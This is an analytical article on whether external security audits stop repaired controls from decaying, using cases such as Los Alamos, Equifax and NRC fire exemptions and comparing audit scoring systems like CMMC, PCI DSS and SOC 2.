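# Do periodic external security audits keep security controls from slipping back?

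## What does it mean for security to relapse, and what could an outside audit do about it?

In an external security audit, people outside an organisation's chain of command examine its security against a stated standard. Nuclear laboratories, firms that hold other people's data and, more recently, developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all face some version of this. Auditors usually return at intervals, partly in the hope that an organisation expecting another audit will maintain the fixes it made after the last one.

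Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, shows why an organization might want outside audits to keep its security from relapsing. In 2004 an inventory suggested that two disks of classified information were missing. The director halted work, in some parts of the laboratory for up to ten months, and staff listed more than 3,400 safety and security deficiencies to correct. Full operations resumed in May 2005. Seventeen months later, during a drug raid on a house, police found classified documents that a contract employee had taken from the laboratory on paper and on a flash drive. *Nuclear Security* (Aloise, Barkakati and Wilshusen, 2008), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, concluded that the laboratory appeared not to have sustained its improvements after 2004.

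### Relapse, and two things that look like it

A security control is any technical, physical or procedural measure used to prevent, detect or limit unauthorised access, theft or misuse. A lock is a control, and so is a rule that nobody may approve their own access. Relapse occurs when a control that had been working fails after a repair or an accepted audit. Anyone who claims a relapse must therefore show that the control once worked, which is not always possible at Los Alamos.

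In 1999, after an earlier scandal, the Secretary of Energy ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices. *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (Friedman, 2007), testimony by the Energy Department's inspector general, reported that Los Alamos had disabled some devices but had left a significant number of USB and similar ports open. The laboratory had also bought locks for its racks of classified computers after a scare in 2002. Managers then decided that racks inside a vault did not need locking if they held no removable media, and nobody ever locked the racks in the vault that Friedman's staff examined. Both controls had never fully worked, so neither relapsed. Describing Los Alamos as a laboratory that improved and then declined tends to obscure that a fair part of the 2006 breach came from fixes left unfinished years before.

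The case of Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, better fits the definition of relapse. Its guard force performed well in an exercise in December 2006 but received the lowest possible rating in April 2008.

A control can also go on working exactly as before while attackers get stronger. The Energy Department's security orders include an estimate of the size and capabilities of the terrorist force that a laboratory must be ready to repel. If the department raises that estimate, a fence that met the old standard may fall short of the new one although nobody has neglected it. (The Security Levels that the research organisation RAND has proposed for AI developers also grade protection by the strength of the attacker.)

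These problems need different remedies. A control that never worked needs someone to finish and test it. A control that stronger attackers can now defeat needs a new design, and an auditor who checks it against last year's standard will pass it. Only relapse is a problem of upkeep, which a returning auditor might plausibly help with.

### Controls on paper and controls in use

The usual American definition of a control assessment is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security control assessment*. Assessors determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can be implemented correctly without operating as intended, or operate as intended without producing the desired outcome. A control that exists only in a document meets none of these conditions.

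An inventory of security equipment would have listed the rack locks at Los Alamos, but they protected nothing while they were left open. Reviewing documents reveals even less about how controls are used. Federal officials told Friedman that they accredited the laboratory's systems by reviewing its security plans, and never inspected the systems themselves because they had only 1.5 staff years for classified security. The vault held several computers, scanners and a printer that were not in the accredited plan.

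A control can operate as intended and still not stop an attacker. Aloise and colleagues found that users of the laboratory's unclassified network had to pass a strong identity check to get in, but once inside they could set up a separate, simple password that gave another way to reach some sensitive information. An auditor who tested only the identity check would have correctly recorded that it worked, but would have missed the simple password.

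"The site passed its audit" can mean at least three things, depending on whether the auditors read the plans, watched the controls in use or tried to get past them. Only the second and third kinds of audit can provide evidence about relapse, because written plans can stay the same while the practices they describe get worse.

### External audits and other kinds of review

An external audit produces findings, which are weaknesses that the auditor records and the organisation is expected to correct. The audit cycle is the time from one external audit to the next. Several other kinds of review also produce findings, and the evidence on relapse often mixes them together.

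Internal auditors know the organisation and can audit it often, but they answer to the same management as the people whose work they judge. At Los Alamos, outside evaluators repeatedly complained that the laboratory's security self-assessments were incomplete and that staff did not always analyse or correct the problems identified.

Like an external auditor, a regulator's inspector is an outsider who often checks against a standard. But the inspector acts under law and the regulator can impose penalties, while a commissioned auditor depends on a contract for access and can only report or withhold approval. Studies of inspections therefore apply to audits only to the extent that the visit itself, rather than the threat of a fine, produced the effect.

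A red-team exercise is a simulated attack on a target. The attackers do not need a standard to work from, and they may chain together small weaknesses that an auditor with a checklist would assess one by one. They learn little about the controls they do not touch. An audit can include such an exercise, as the 2008 evaluation of Livermore did with a mock terrorist attack on a sensitive building.

The weapons laboratories faced nearly all of these at once. The local office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the laboratories, surveyed security every year and also decided how much of its fee the Los Alamos contractor earned. The Energy Department's Office of Independent Oversight typically evaluated sites with weapons-grade material every 18 months. This office is outside NNSA and comes closest to an external auditor, although both are part of the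 Energy Department.

### How an audit could prevent relapse

The simplest way an outside audit could help is by finding faults. People who work beside a broken control stop noticing it, or notice it and assume that someone else has dealt with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, argues that outsiders bring scepticism and a wider range of expertise. It cites government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems in AI models that the developers then fixed before release. This is evidence that outside review can lead to repairs, though it doesn't show whether the repairs lasted.

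An audit can also force a repair that managers would otherwise postpone, because a written finding has an owner and, usually, a deadline. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a procedure for managing security risk, lists a report, remedial action and a plan with milestones among the outcomes of an assessment. How well this works depends on someone going back to check that the repair was made. At Los Alamos, external evaluators had for years criticised the process used to ensure that staff completed their corrective actions.

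Finding and forcing both happen after a control has failed, so they can shorten a relapse but cannot prevent it from starting. Suppose a control breaks at a random moment in a two-year audit cycle, nobody inside notices, and the auditors are sure to catch it when they come. On average, it will have been broken for a year by then. Inspectors normally examined the classified computer systems at Los Alamos every two years, but Friedman found that about four years had passed since the last inspection. With a gap that long, the average rises to two years.

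Deterrence could keep controls from slipping between audits, because managers who expect an auditor and would face consequences for a bad report have a reason to maintain those controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards, but they do not measure this effect. However, the threat of a bad report gives managers a reason to have controls working only on the day of the audit. They face no penalty for neglect that staff can reverse in the two weeks before it.

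Money is the other influence that could last through the whole cycle. Security competes for funds with work that brings in revenue or prestige, and its successes are invisible. Computer-security staff at Los Alamos told GAO that they lacked funds to fix known problems, while NNSA officials said the laboratory had not justified its requests. An outsider's finding is one kind of justification, and it is harder to dismiss than a request from the security chief. But it may secure money for equipment more easily than for maintenance, because a purchase closes the finding and maintenance never fully does.

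### How an audit could fail, or do harm

The most obvious way for an audit to fail is for staff to prepare only for the visit. If they know the date, they can finish overdue maintenance, drill the guards and clean up the access lists, then let all of it lapse. The auditor's report will be accurate at the time of the visit but of little use a month later. Findings can also go out of date without any bad faith when systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

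False confidence is worse because it changes what other people do. Six months before Livermore's guard force received its bottom rating, the local NNSA office had rated the laboratory's security 100 per cent satisfactory. Aloise and colleagues report that the later inspectors found the earlier survey was not comprehensive and its ratings did not reflect what the surveyors had observed. Managers and overseers who believe such a rating have less reason to check for themselves, so a poor audit can leave a site less safe than no audit would. People may also read too much into a competent audit. Financial auditors speak of an "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, while the profession promises much less.

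Audits can also lead organisations to concentrate on whatever earns a score. For 2008, NNSA tied $1.43 million of the Los Alamos contractor's fee to objective measures of physical security. All but $30,000 of that rewarded compliance, including milestones such as publishing policies and completing scheduled maintenance. A senior NNSA official conceded that compliance did not ensure an effective programme. The previous year, the contractor had earned $2.4 million of a possible $2.7 million on such measures, even though the flash-drive breach occurred that year, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). NNSA did penalise the breach by paying only 35 per cent of a separate sum of more than $10 million, which depended on its own judgement of the laboratory's leadership rather than on the objective measures.

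### Why stolen model weights stay stolen

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them "the learned parameters of trained models". They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough computing power. According to RAND, a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights.

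Most of a developer's safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer can monitor customers who use the model through its own service, but not a thief who runs a copy elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove those refusals with further training, as Sella Nevo of RAND explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the same reason for guarding weights. A developer can't cancel a stolen model the way it can a stolen password, and it can't know how many copies exist. Newer models may eventually make the stolen one less valuable, but Nevo thinks how much that helps depends on what the thief wanted it for.

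An audit that finds a broken control after model weights have been stolen protects only the next model. Deterrence and steady upkeep of controls therefore matter more for weights than for assets the owner can recover or replace.

### Four tests of "prevents relapse"

People who say that audits prevent relapse may mean any of four things:

1. More controls comply with the standard on the day of the audit.
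2. Controls decay more slowly after the auditors leave.
3. Auditors record fewer repeat findings, meaning weaknesses that they record again after the organisation reported them as corrected.
4. Fewer real breaches occur.

Compliance on audit day is the easiest measure to collect, but it is the weakest evidence that controls keep working between audits. For example, one site might have 95 per cent of its controls working on the day of its yearly audit, falling steadily to 65 per cent just before the next. Another might start at 85 per cent and fall steadily to 80. The first site scores better at every audit, but the second has more working controls on average over the year (82.5 per cent against 80). An attacker who can choose when to strike will care most about the low point just before the next audit, when the second site is 15 percentage points ahead.

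"Relapse" literally refers to the rate at which controls decay, so measuring that rate is the most direct test of whether audits prevent it. This test also has the least data, because someone has to measure the controls between audits, through unannounced checks or continuous monitoring (automated or frequent checks throughout the cycle).

Repeat findings are a workable substitute because auditors already record them, but they can mislead. Evaluators criticised the self-assessments at Los Alamos in five fiscal years between 2003 and 2008. That counts as relapse only if the laboratory fixed them at some point in between; otherwise, the original problem was never repaired. The number of repeat findings can also fall because auditors stopped looking in the same place.

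Breach counts are a poor measure of security, even though breaches are what everyone cares about. Serious breaches are rare at any single site, so a decade without one may be luck. Many also go undetected. Los Alamos did not discover its 2006 loss itself, and Friedman thought the loss might never have come to light without a chance police search. Theft of model weights is even harder to detect because an intruder can copy them and leave the original file untouched, as SecurityWeek noted. An audit that leads an organisation to install better detection may also raise the number of known breaches while the true number falls.

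## Why do controls decay after they have been fixed?

A repaired control keeps working only while people keep putting effort into it. Someone has to renew its certificates and remove leavers from its access list, and everyone else has to tolerate the delay it causes. Researchers in safety engineering, sociology, computer security and management have tried to explain why that effort declines. None of their four main theories came from observing security controls between audits, so any implications for audits are inferred.

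### Pressure from the main work

Jens Rasmussen, who researched industrial risk, described everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, staff have more work than they will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and staff try to avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both habits tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, which Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, called a "systematic migration toward the boundary".

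Several layers of defence can hide the decay, because breaking one layer has no immediate, visible effect. Someone who props open an inner door sees no harm while the outer gate is locked, and may not know that the guard at the gate has started relying on the inner door.

Rasmussen's examples include the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. The company had transferred the ship to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure. Operations managers were pushing to save time, and the ship carried excess passengers and overloaded trucks. People in separate departments had made these choices to save money or time, and none could easily see how the choices combined.

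Rasmussen relied on field studies and on reports of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators write those reports only when something has gone badly wrong, so they can't show how many organisations faced the same pressure without drifting. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates the theory on a computer and reproduces the drift, but this tests the theory's logic rather than how real organisations behave.

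An auditor can show managers how close they have come to the boundary, and Rasmussen thought making the boundary visible was the most promising remedy. But the auditor can't remove the pressure that moves managers toward the boundary. An audit counters that pressure only if managers lose something they care about after a bad result, such as a contract or part of a fee.

### Workarounds

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the burdens and benefits of complying, for themselves and for the organisation, and that their willingness to comply is limited, like a financial budget. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides from the research network SoS-VO, the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden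 that could be measured, and it adds up across tasks. So a new control added after an incident could make employees less willing to follow an older one, even though nobody changed the older one.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed 118 interviews at one multinational company and found many examples of employees working around security controls. Thirteen people described employees using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long to arrive. One new team member waited about four months and got his access when he was about to leave. Forty-three people had used unapproved workarounds when security blocked their work, such as changing a file's extension so that it would get through. Most interviewees weren't careless, as 108 of the 118 said they took active steps to protect information.

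These interviews show that workarounds are common in one company, but they aren't direct evidence of relapse. The researchers recruited volunteers through a company newsletter and interviewed each of them once, so they could not tell whether compliance had ever been better.

An auditor who checks only the login records will see authorised accounts being used for authorised tasks. To find borrowed logins, the auditor has to compare the records with who was at work, or ask staff in confidence. Eight interviewees said their reports of security problems went unnoticed, but an outside auditor may be able to get the same complaints heard. If the auditor reports that staff share passwords, the response will probably be more training, whereas reporting that access takes four months might lead someone to fix the delay.

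### Permissions that nobody takes back

People complain until they get the access they need, but they have little reason to report having too much. Nineteen employees in a study by Kirlappos and colleagues had concerns about how their company managed access. One said that five or six people still had a password after leaving the business or moving elsewhere in it.

Accounts left open after staff leave are probably the kind of decay that an outside audit can detect most easily. The auditor compares the list of accounts with the list of current staff and asks about any that don't match. Shared passwords are harder to check because no list shows who still knows them, so the organisation has to change them whenever someone leaves.

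Exceptions to rules can accumulate in the same way. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactors to protect the cables needed for a safe shutdown, for example with fire barriers. In 2008 GAO reported that the NRC had granted about 900 exemptions to individual reactors since 1981. Under 15 exemptions, staff at one site relied on 584 manual actions, such as stopping a pump by hand if a fire made it malfunction.

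A plant had to show that its alternative was equally safe to get an exemption, so an exemption is not in itself a relapse. However, the NRC had no central database of exemptions, and one of its commissioners complained of a "patchwork of requirements". An auditor can check whether the grounds for each exemption still hold only by finding out what was exempted and why.

### Changes that leave a control behind

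Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect encrypted traffic. When the certificate expired, that traffic passed through uninspected.

Attackers broke in during May 2017 and stayed for 76 days. They sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases, according to the House Oversight Committee (2018), and reached the personal information of at least 145.5 million people, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018). The two investigations differ on how long the device had not been inspecting traffic. The committee gives 19 months, while GAO, as quoted by SecureWorld, says the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. An administrator found the problem during a routine check. TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach* notes that Equifax's list of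 administrators who should receive alerts about software flaws was also out of date. In both cases, circumstances had changed and nobody had updated the control.

A performance test, such as sending a harmless imitation of an attack through an encrypted connection, would have revealed the fault but, as with the rack locks at Los Alamos, an inventory would not have. A yearly test would have fallen within the gap at least once before the attackers arrived if the committee's figure is right, but might not have if GAO's is. An automatic warning about the expiry date would not have depended on an auditor's timetable.

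### Temporary measures that become permanent

When fire-protection equipment breaks, the NRC allows a nuclear plant to use a compensatory measure without prior approval until it makes the repair. Often this is a fire watch, in which workers patrol the area or stand guard. GAO found that some plants had kept such measures going for years instead of doing the repairs. (Patrols also stood in for broken cameras at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, before intruders got in in 2012.)

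A fire watch removes the urgency from the repair, and the watch itself can decay. POGO, a watchdog group, pointed out that a patrol can spot a fire only after it has started, and that the NRC had recorded missed patrols and workers asleep on watch.

An auditor can easily find out when a fire watch began, but without a time limit, the watch can pass inspection however long it has lasted. GAO recommended that the NRC set a limit. The NRC (2008) replied that such measures gave adequate protection until plants complied fully, although relying on them for long periods was "not ideal". When GAO followed up in 2012, the NRC had taken some action but had not implemented the recommendation.

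### Rules whose reasons have left the building

Some plant operators told GAO that NRC officials had approved manual actions verbally and never put the approval in writing. Once the people who had those conversations retire or change jobs, their successors can't tell whether an action was a deliberate exception or an old mistake. Strict rules can be lost in a similar way, because someone who never saw the incident behind a rule may think it is pointless bureaucracy and drop it.

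An outside auditor can ask whoever now runs a control what it is for, and record a finding if they don't know. The auditor's old reports may contain a reason the organisation has lost. But this only works if someone wrote the reason down before the people who knew it left.

### Danger that comes to look normal

A control can also decay while everyone involved is paying attention to it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it consistently. She had begun studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because it looked like managers had broken rules.

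Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers examined the joints after flights, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, but they lacked enough data to persuade the managers. The shuttle launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

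Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the normalisation of deviance. Staff had come to understand the problem in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted from the book in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*). Her evidence shows in unusual detail how people reasoned at the time, but it comes from one programme, which she chose because it had failed.

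An auditor who checked whether NASA followed its own procedure would have had little to report. Asking why the O-rings were suffering damage at all would have been more useful. Outside auditors could be good at comparing a control's current state with its original standard, rather than with last year's report, as long as they haven't also grown used to the problem.

### Fear that fades

In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, and the investigators' report echoed many of the earlier findings about Challenger. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used the two accidents to build a theory of why organisations improve and then slip back. After a serious error, organisations focus more on safety and less on goals such as innovation. This effect then weakens, and the shift back to other goals leads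 to the next error.

UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion* (2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. They then became less cautious. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, lists staff turnover and new leadership among the causes but considers complacency after a quiet period the most common.

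Patents and drug tests are only rough measures of attention, though. A company in trouble over one drug might run more trials because a regulator wants them, and stop when the regulator is satisfied. The study doesn't show whether any particular control lapsed.

A bad audit report might stand in for the missing accident and remind managers what could happen. A clean one could do the opposite.

### Findings closed on paper

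In June 2006 the NRC told nuclear plants to resolve their unapproved manual actions by March 2009. Plants could change the equipment so that nobody needed to act by hand, or apply for an exemption. Staff at most of the plants GAO visited said they would apply for exemptions or move to newer, risk-based rules, because modifying the plant would take too many resources.

NRC officials expected to review some of the applications in detail, but they had no short-term plans to examine the unapproved manual actions at plants that had sought exemptions. At one site, workers would have had to complete more than 20 manual actions within 25 minutes of a fire, and it is hard to judge from an application whether they could.

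Auditors have more power over this cause of decay than over any other, because they can refuse to close a finding until they have tested the control.

### What should happen after the auditors leave?

Rasmussen's theory implies that controls decline gradually, with a lot of day-to-day variation. The rate would stay roughly steady only if the pressure on money and time did, and controls should slip faster when either runs short. He thought efforts to build a safety culture worked only while they acted as "a continuous pressure" against the demands of the job. By that reasoning, controls should start drifting again once the auditors leave, but there is no reason to expect them to collapse.

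The compliance budget better explains a sudden drop. If staff follow a tedious rule because auditors are in the building, they no longer benefit from following it once the auditors leave, but it is still tedious. The theory would not explain the same decay in a control that takes staff almost no effort.

If deviating from the rules has become normal, the auditors' departure should make no difference, because staff already believe they are complying. Standards would slip a little each time people accepted a new problem and treated it as the starting point for the next decision.

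Organisational oscillation implies that controls recover after a serious failure and then weaken again. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, simulates this pattern. Between errors, attention A falls according to dA/dt = −A/T, where a larger T means a slower decline. After time T, about 37 per cent of the original attention is left. Attention falls fastest just after an error, when it is highest. Liu and Triantis collected no new data, so this curve is an assumption rather than a measurement.

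Read strictly, the oscillation theory implies that audits can do little, since only a serious error brings attention back. But UT Austin News lists the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve a new drug among the possible results of a serious error. That decision comes from outside the company, which can lose a product before any patient is harmed. If companies respond to refusals as they do to drug withdrawals, a failed audit with similar consequences might also start a recovery.

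Someone who tested the same controls against the original standard every month between audits could begin to tell these patterns apart. They would also find failures that none of the four theories describes well. For example, a control that depends on a certificate can work perfectly until the certificate expires and then fail immediately, regardless of when the last audit took place.

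## How are external security audits designed and scored?

Auditors can tell whether a repair has lasted only if they retest the same control in the same way and against the same standard. Whether they can do that depends largely on decisions made before they arrive.

### What the auditors check

A standard can list measures to take or results to achieve. US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet NIST's fixed list of 110 requirements. The US Department of Energy has moved towards results. Its *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order that replaced eight earlier ones in August, rejects "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" in favour of protection based on each site's risks. Contracts will define what each contractor must achieve.

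A fixed list of requirements is easier to audit the same way every year, while requirements written for one site can be updated to address new attacks. But if they change between two audits, the results are no longer directly comparable.

The scope of an audit is the set of systems, buildings and people it covers. Defence contractors are scored under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a section of federal regulations published on eCFR, counts a requirement as met if it doesn't apply to the contractor. For example, a contractor with no public systems gets credit for the requirement to separate them from its internal ones. That is fair, but it means a contractor could also improve its results by moving a troublesome system out of scope. Anyone comparing two audits has to check that both covered the same things.

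Auditors rarely have time to test everything in scope, so they take a sample. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's accounts belong to people who have left. An auditor who checks 20 accounts at random has about a 36 per cent chance of finding none of them, so a clean result after a bad one may be due to luck rather than better controls.

Auditors who choose sites by risk find more problems, but their results are harder to compare from year to year. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews companies that hold US classified information. It oversees more than 12,500 facilities and completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). The agency scores facilities on 17 risk indicators to help decide which to review first. This is a sensible use of its staff, but the facilities it reviews may have weaker security than the rest, and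 the next year's reviews may cover a different group.

To find controls that have slipped back, auditors could retest every control that failed last time, plus a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, staff would soon learn that auditors test only the controls that failed last time.

### How closely they look, and when

Auditors can read documents, interview staff, run technical tests or simulate an attack. CMMC assessors are not allowed to accept drafts or unapproved policies as evidence. The Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Security Evaluations*, a web page archived in 2009, describes a more demanding mix of announced inspections, unannounced red-team exercises and continuous remote testing.

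GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and participants in eight of them said site visits were critical for spotting failures to comply. One recalled that when visits resumed after the pandemic, reviewers found a great many tasks undone, including software patches. Another said many contractors had documents for an insider threat programme, meant to stop people from misusing legitimate access, but no real plan for carrying it out. GAO was collecting impressions rather than counts, and reviewers who want more staff have some reason to stress the value of visits. Still, a review of documents alone would probably have missed both problems.

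Auditors also need to examine controls equally closely each time. If they read policies one year and run technical tests the next, they will probably find more failures even if no controls have slipped. If they switch from tests to reading policies, results can improve even though controls have slipped.

An audit may cover a single date or a longer period. A single-date audit can't show a later collapse in security. A participant in GAO's focus groups said a contractor's "really great security program a year ago" could collapse because the security staff had changed.

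### What closes a finding

The weakest form of follow-up is to accept the organisation's word that it has fixed a problem. Under the stricter CMMC, a contractor that falls short on some requirements can receive a conditional pass while it fixes them, but Deloitte (2024) notes that a second assessment must confirm the fixes. The Department of Energy has described follow-up reviews in which its own overseers checked whether corrective actions were effective.

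A test soon after a repair can show that the repair worked, but someone has to test it again after attention has moved elsewhere to learn whether it lasts. After the 2006 breach at Los Alamos, the Secretary of Energy ordered the laboratory to correct its management failures. GAO criticised the laboratory's proposed actions because they were only short-term, with completion planned for December 2008. An auditor could have confirmed that month that every action was complete without learning whether the improvements would last through 2009.

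### Seven ways to grade the results

The Department of Energy has traditionally graded each security topic at a site, such as planning or training. *Section 701 Surveys Reviews and self assessments*, an archived guide, defines the grades as satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory, depending on whether the site fully meets, partly meets or does not meet its protection objectives. The site also receives a composite rating. The form in the department's *Safeguards and Security Survey Report* (1994) had spaces for the previous rating and unresolved findings, so a reader could see whether the composite rating had changed.

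It is less clear which sites still receive these grades. The August 2026 order cancelled the Department of Energy's earlier orders on its security programme, but existing contracts keep the old requirements until someone changes them. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments also carries out independent evaluations, according to the department's *Assessments*.

The NRC grades individual findings at power reactors by colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. More serious findings generally lead to more inspection. The NRC withholds most details of security findings from the public, so outsiders can't easily track one weakness from year to year.

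DCSA gives each facility one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Reviewers check compliance with the rules for protecting classified information and also consider management support and employee awareness across the company. The rating affects how long the facility has to correct its weaknesses.

CMMC has three levels, and the Defense Department is phasing it in over three years under its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet. It loses five for requirements that, if unmet, could lead to significant exploitation of the network. Two requirements allow partial credit. For example, a contractor loses five points if it does not require multifactor authentication for any users, but three if it requires it only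 for remote and privileged users. The lowest possible score is −203 and the minimum passing score is 88, according to the Defense Department chief information officer's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*.

Businesses that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard. Assessors generally record each requirement they test as in place or not in place. A company that can't meet a requirement as written because of a technical or business constraint can use an alternative, called a compensating control.

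Companies use SOC 2 reports, which follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, to reassure customers about their security. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, often several months or a year, and describes the tests and their results.

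Inspectors general at US federal agencies grade information security by maturity, meaning how well established an agency's processes are. The five levels are ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimised. An agency with good written policies that staff only sometimes follow is at the second level. A programme generally has to reach the fourth level to be considered effective.

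### Twenty controls, audited twice

Suppose an organisation has 20 controls, and 8 fail the first audit. Staff fix all 8. A year later 5 controls fail, including 4 of the original 8.

The pass rate has risen from 60 per cent to 75 per cent, yet half the repairs have relapsed. Only 1 of the 12 controls that passed the first audit has failed since, so the repaired controls were six times as likely to fail as the others. (That one failure is a relapse too, because the control had been working, but it is not a repeat finding.)

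Another organisation could have the same two pass rates, but with all 5 of its later failures among the 12 controls that originally passed. Its repairs would all have lasted, and its problem would be maintaining the controls that already worked. Managers therefore can't choose the right remedy from the pass rate alone.

| System | Likely result at the second audit | Would it reveal the failed repairs? |
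|---|---|---|
| Energy Department grades | A grade for each topic and for the site | Not from the grades, and a finding that staff had closed may appear as new |
| NRC colours | A colour for each finding | Not from the colours, though an inspector's written account might |
| DCSA ratings | One rating for the facility | No |
| CMMC points | A total, based on a result for each requirement | Not from the total, but comparing both years' results could |
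| PCI DSS | Each requirement in place or not in place | Yes, if the reader has both years' results and staff did not fix the failures before the final report |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An opinion on design at one date | No, because the auditor does not test operation over time |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Test results for a period | Yes, if the reader compares reports and the auditor tested the same controls |
| Federal maturity levels | A level for each area of security | Only indirectly, if the relapses keep the agency below "consistently implemented" |

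The audit systems that could reveal relapses all record a result for each control. Someone still has to compare two reports to see that a control has relapsed, and a customer who receives only the latest report can't do that.

CMMC's weights help to show how serious a failure is, but not its history. Suppose a contractor meets its other 90 requirements. The 4 controls that relapse are worth five points each, and every other failed control is worth one. At the first audit the contractor loses 24 points and scores 86. A year later it loses 21 and scores 89, which is above the minimum even though its 4 most important repairs have failed. It might still not pass, because a separate rule requires contractors to fully meet critical requirements.

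The same contractor might score far higher with good paperwork, because the scoring rules count a temporary deficiency as met if the contractor has a plan that includes reviews and shows progress towards a correction. If the assessor accepts all 4 relapses on those terms, the contractor loses one point instead of 21 and scores 109. Equipment will sometimes break, and a contractor that spots the fault and is repairing it deserves some credit, but this rule scores a broken control under repair the same as one that has worked all year.

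A final PCI DSS report can omit lapses in controls that staff fixed before the final assessment. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) therefore analysed draft interim reports, which assessors write before that assessment and which record such lapses. If assessors found 5 of 20 controls failing at the interim stage and staff fixed them in time, Verizon's "control gap", the number of failed controls divided by the number expected, would be 25 per cent in the interim report and could be zero in the final one.

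### Measures that bear directly on relapse

The repeat-finding rate is the most direct measure an ordinary audit can provide, but it needs a clear denominator. In the example, 4 of the 8 repairs failed (50 per cent), and those 4 repeats make up most of the 5 current findings (80 per cent). The first figure measures how well repairs last. The second is a poor way to judge them because it can rise just because the organisation has fewer new problems.

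The auditors also have to retest the repaired controls, because a random sample of 5 of the 20 controls has about a 28 per cent chance of missing all 4 failed repairs. Even then, one pair of audits can reveal a problem but can't measure the failure rate precisely, because there are only 8 repairs. If these are treated as independent trials, 4 failures are statistically compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

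Organisations often have the necessary records but cannot use them. DCSA tracks weaknesses at thousands of facilities, yet GAO found that DCSA's data system could not identify trends. Officials had to export the data to do so, and headquarters did not publish an annual report on the trends.

The age of open findings shows how long known weaknesses have gone uncorrected. DCSA had 1,032 open findings at the end of September 2025. Of these, 225 (22 per cent) were still open more than 90 days after the review, including 53 that had been open for at least 200 days.

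The average age of findings can still be low when controls keep slipping back. If staff fix a control quickly but it breaks again, the failure is recorded as a new finding. In the 20-control example, all 5 findings would be new at the second audit. Auditors can instead reopen the original finding with its original date, which would make 4 of the 5 a year old.

Counts of closed recommendations are also incomplete. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that the Energy Department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations on unclassified cybersecurity, leaving 44 open. The inspector general also made 79 new recommendations during fiscal year 2024. The 44 open recommendations are mostly evidence that the department was slow to make repairs, rather than evidence of relapse. Detecting relapse would require knowing how many of the 79 new recommendations concerned weaknesses that the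 department had previously fixed.

The share of the audit cycle during which a control was working comes closest to what an attacker cares about. For a group of equally important controls, the measure is the average of their shares. In the example, the pass rate is 75 per cent regardless of when the 5 failures happened between the audits. But the 20 controls were working 77 per cent of the time on average if the failures all happened a month after the first audit, and 98 per cent if they all happened a month before the second.

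This measure requires a record of when each control stopped working. An alarm system or a network device may keep one automatically, but staff rarely log the day they began sharing a password. For such controls, auditors can estimate the measure from unannounced checks spread across the cycle. The average can also hide the period when controls were weakest, which is when an attacker would choose to act.

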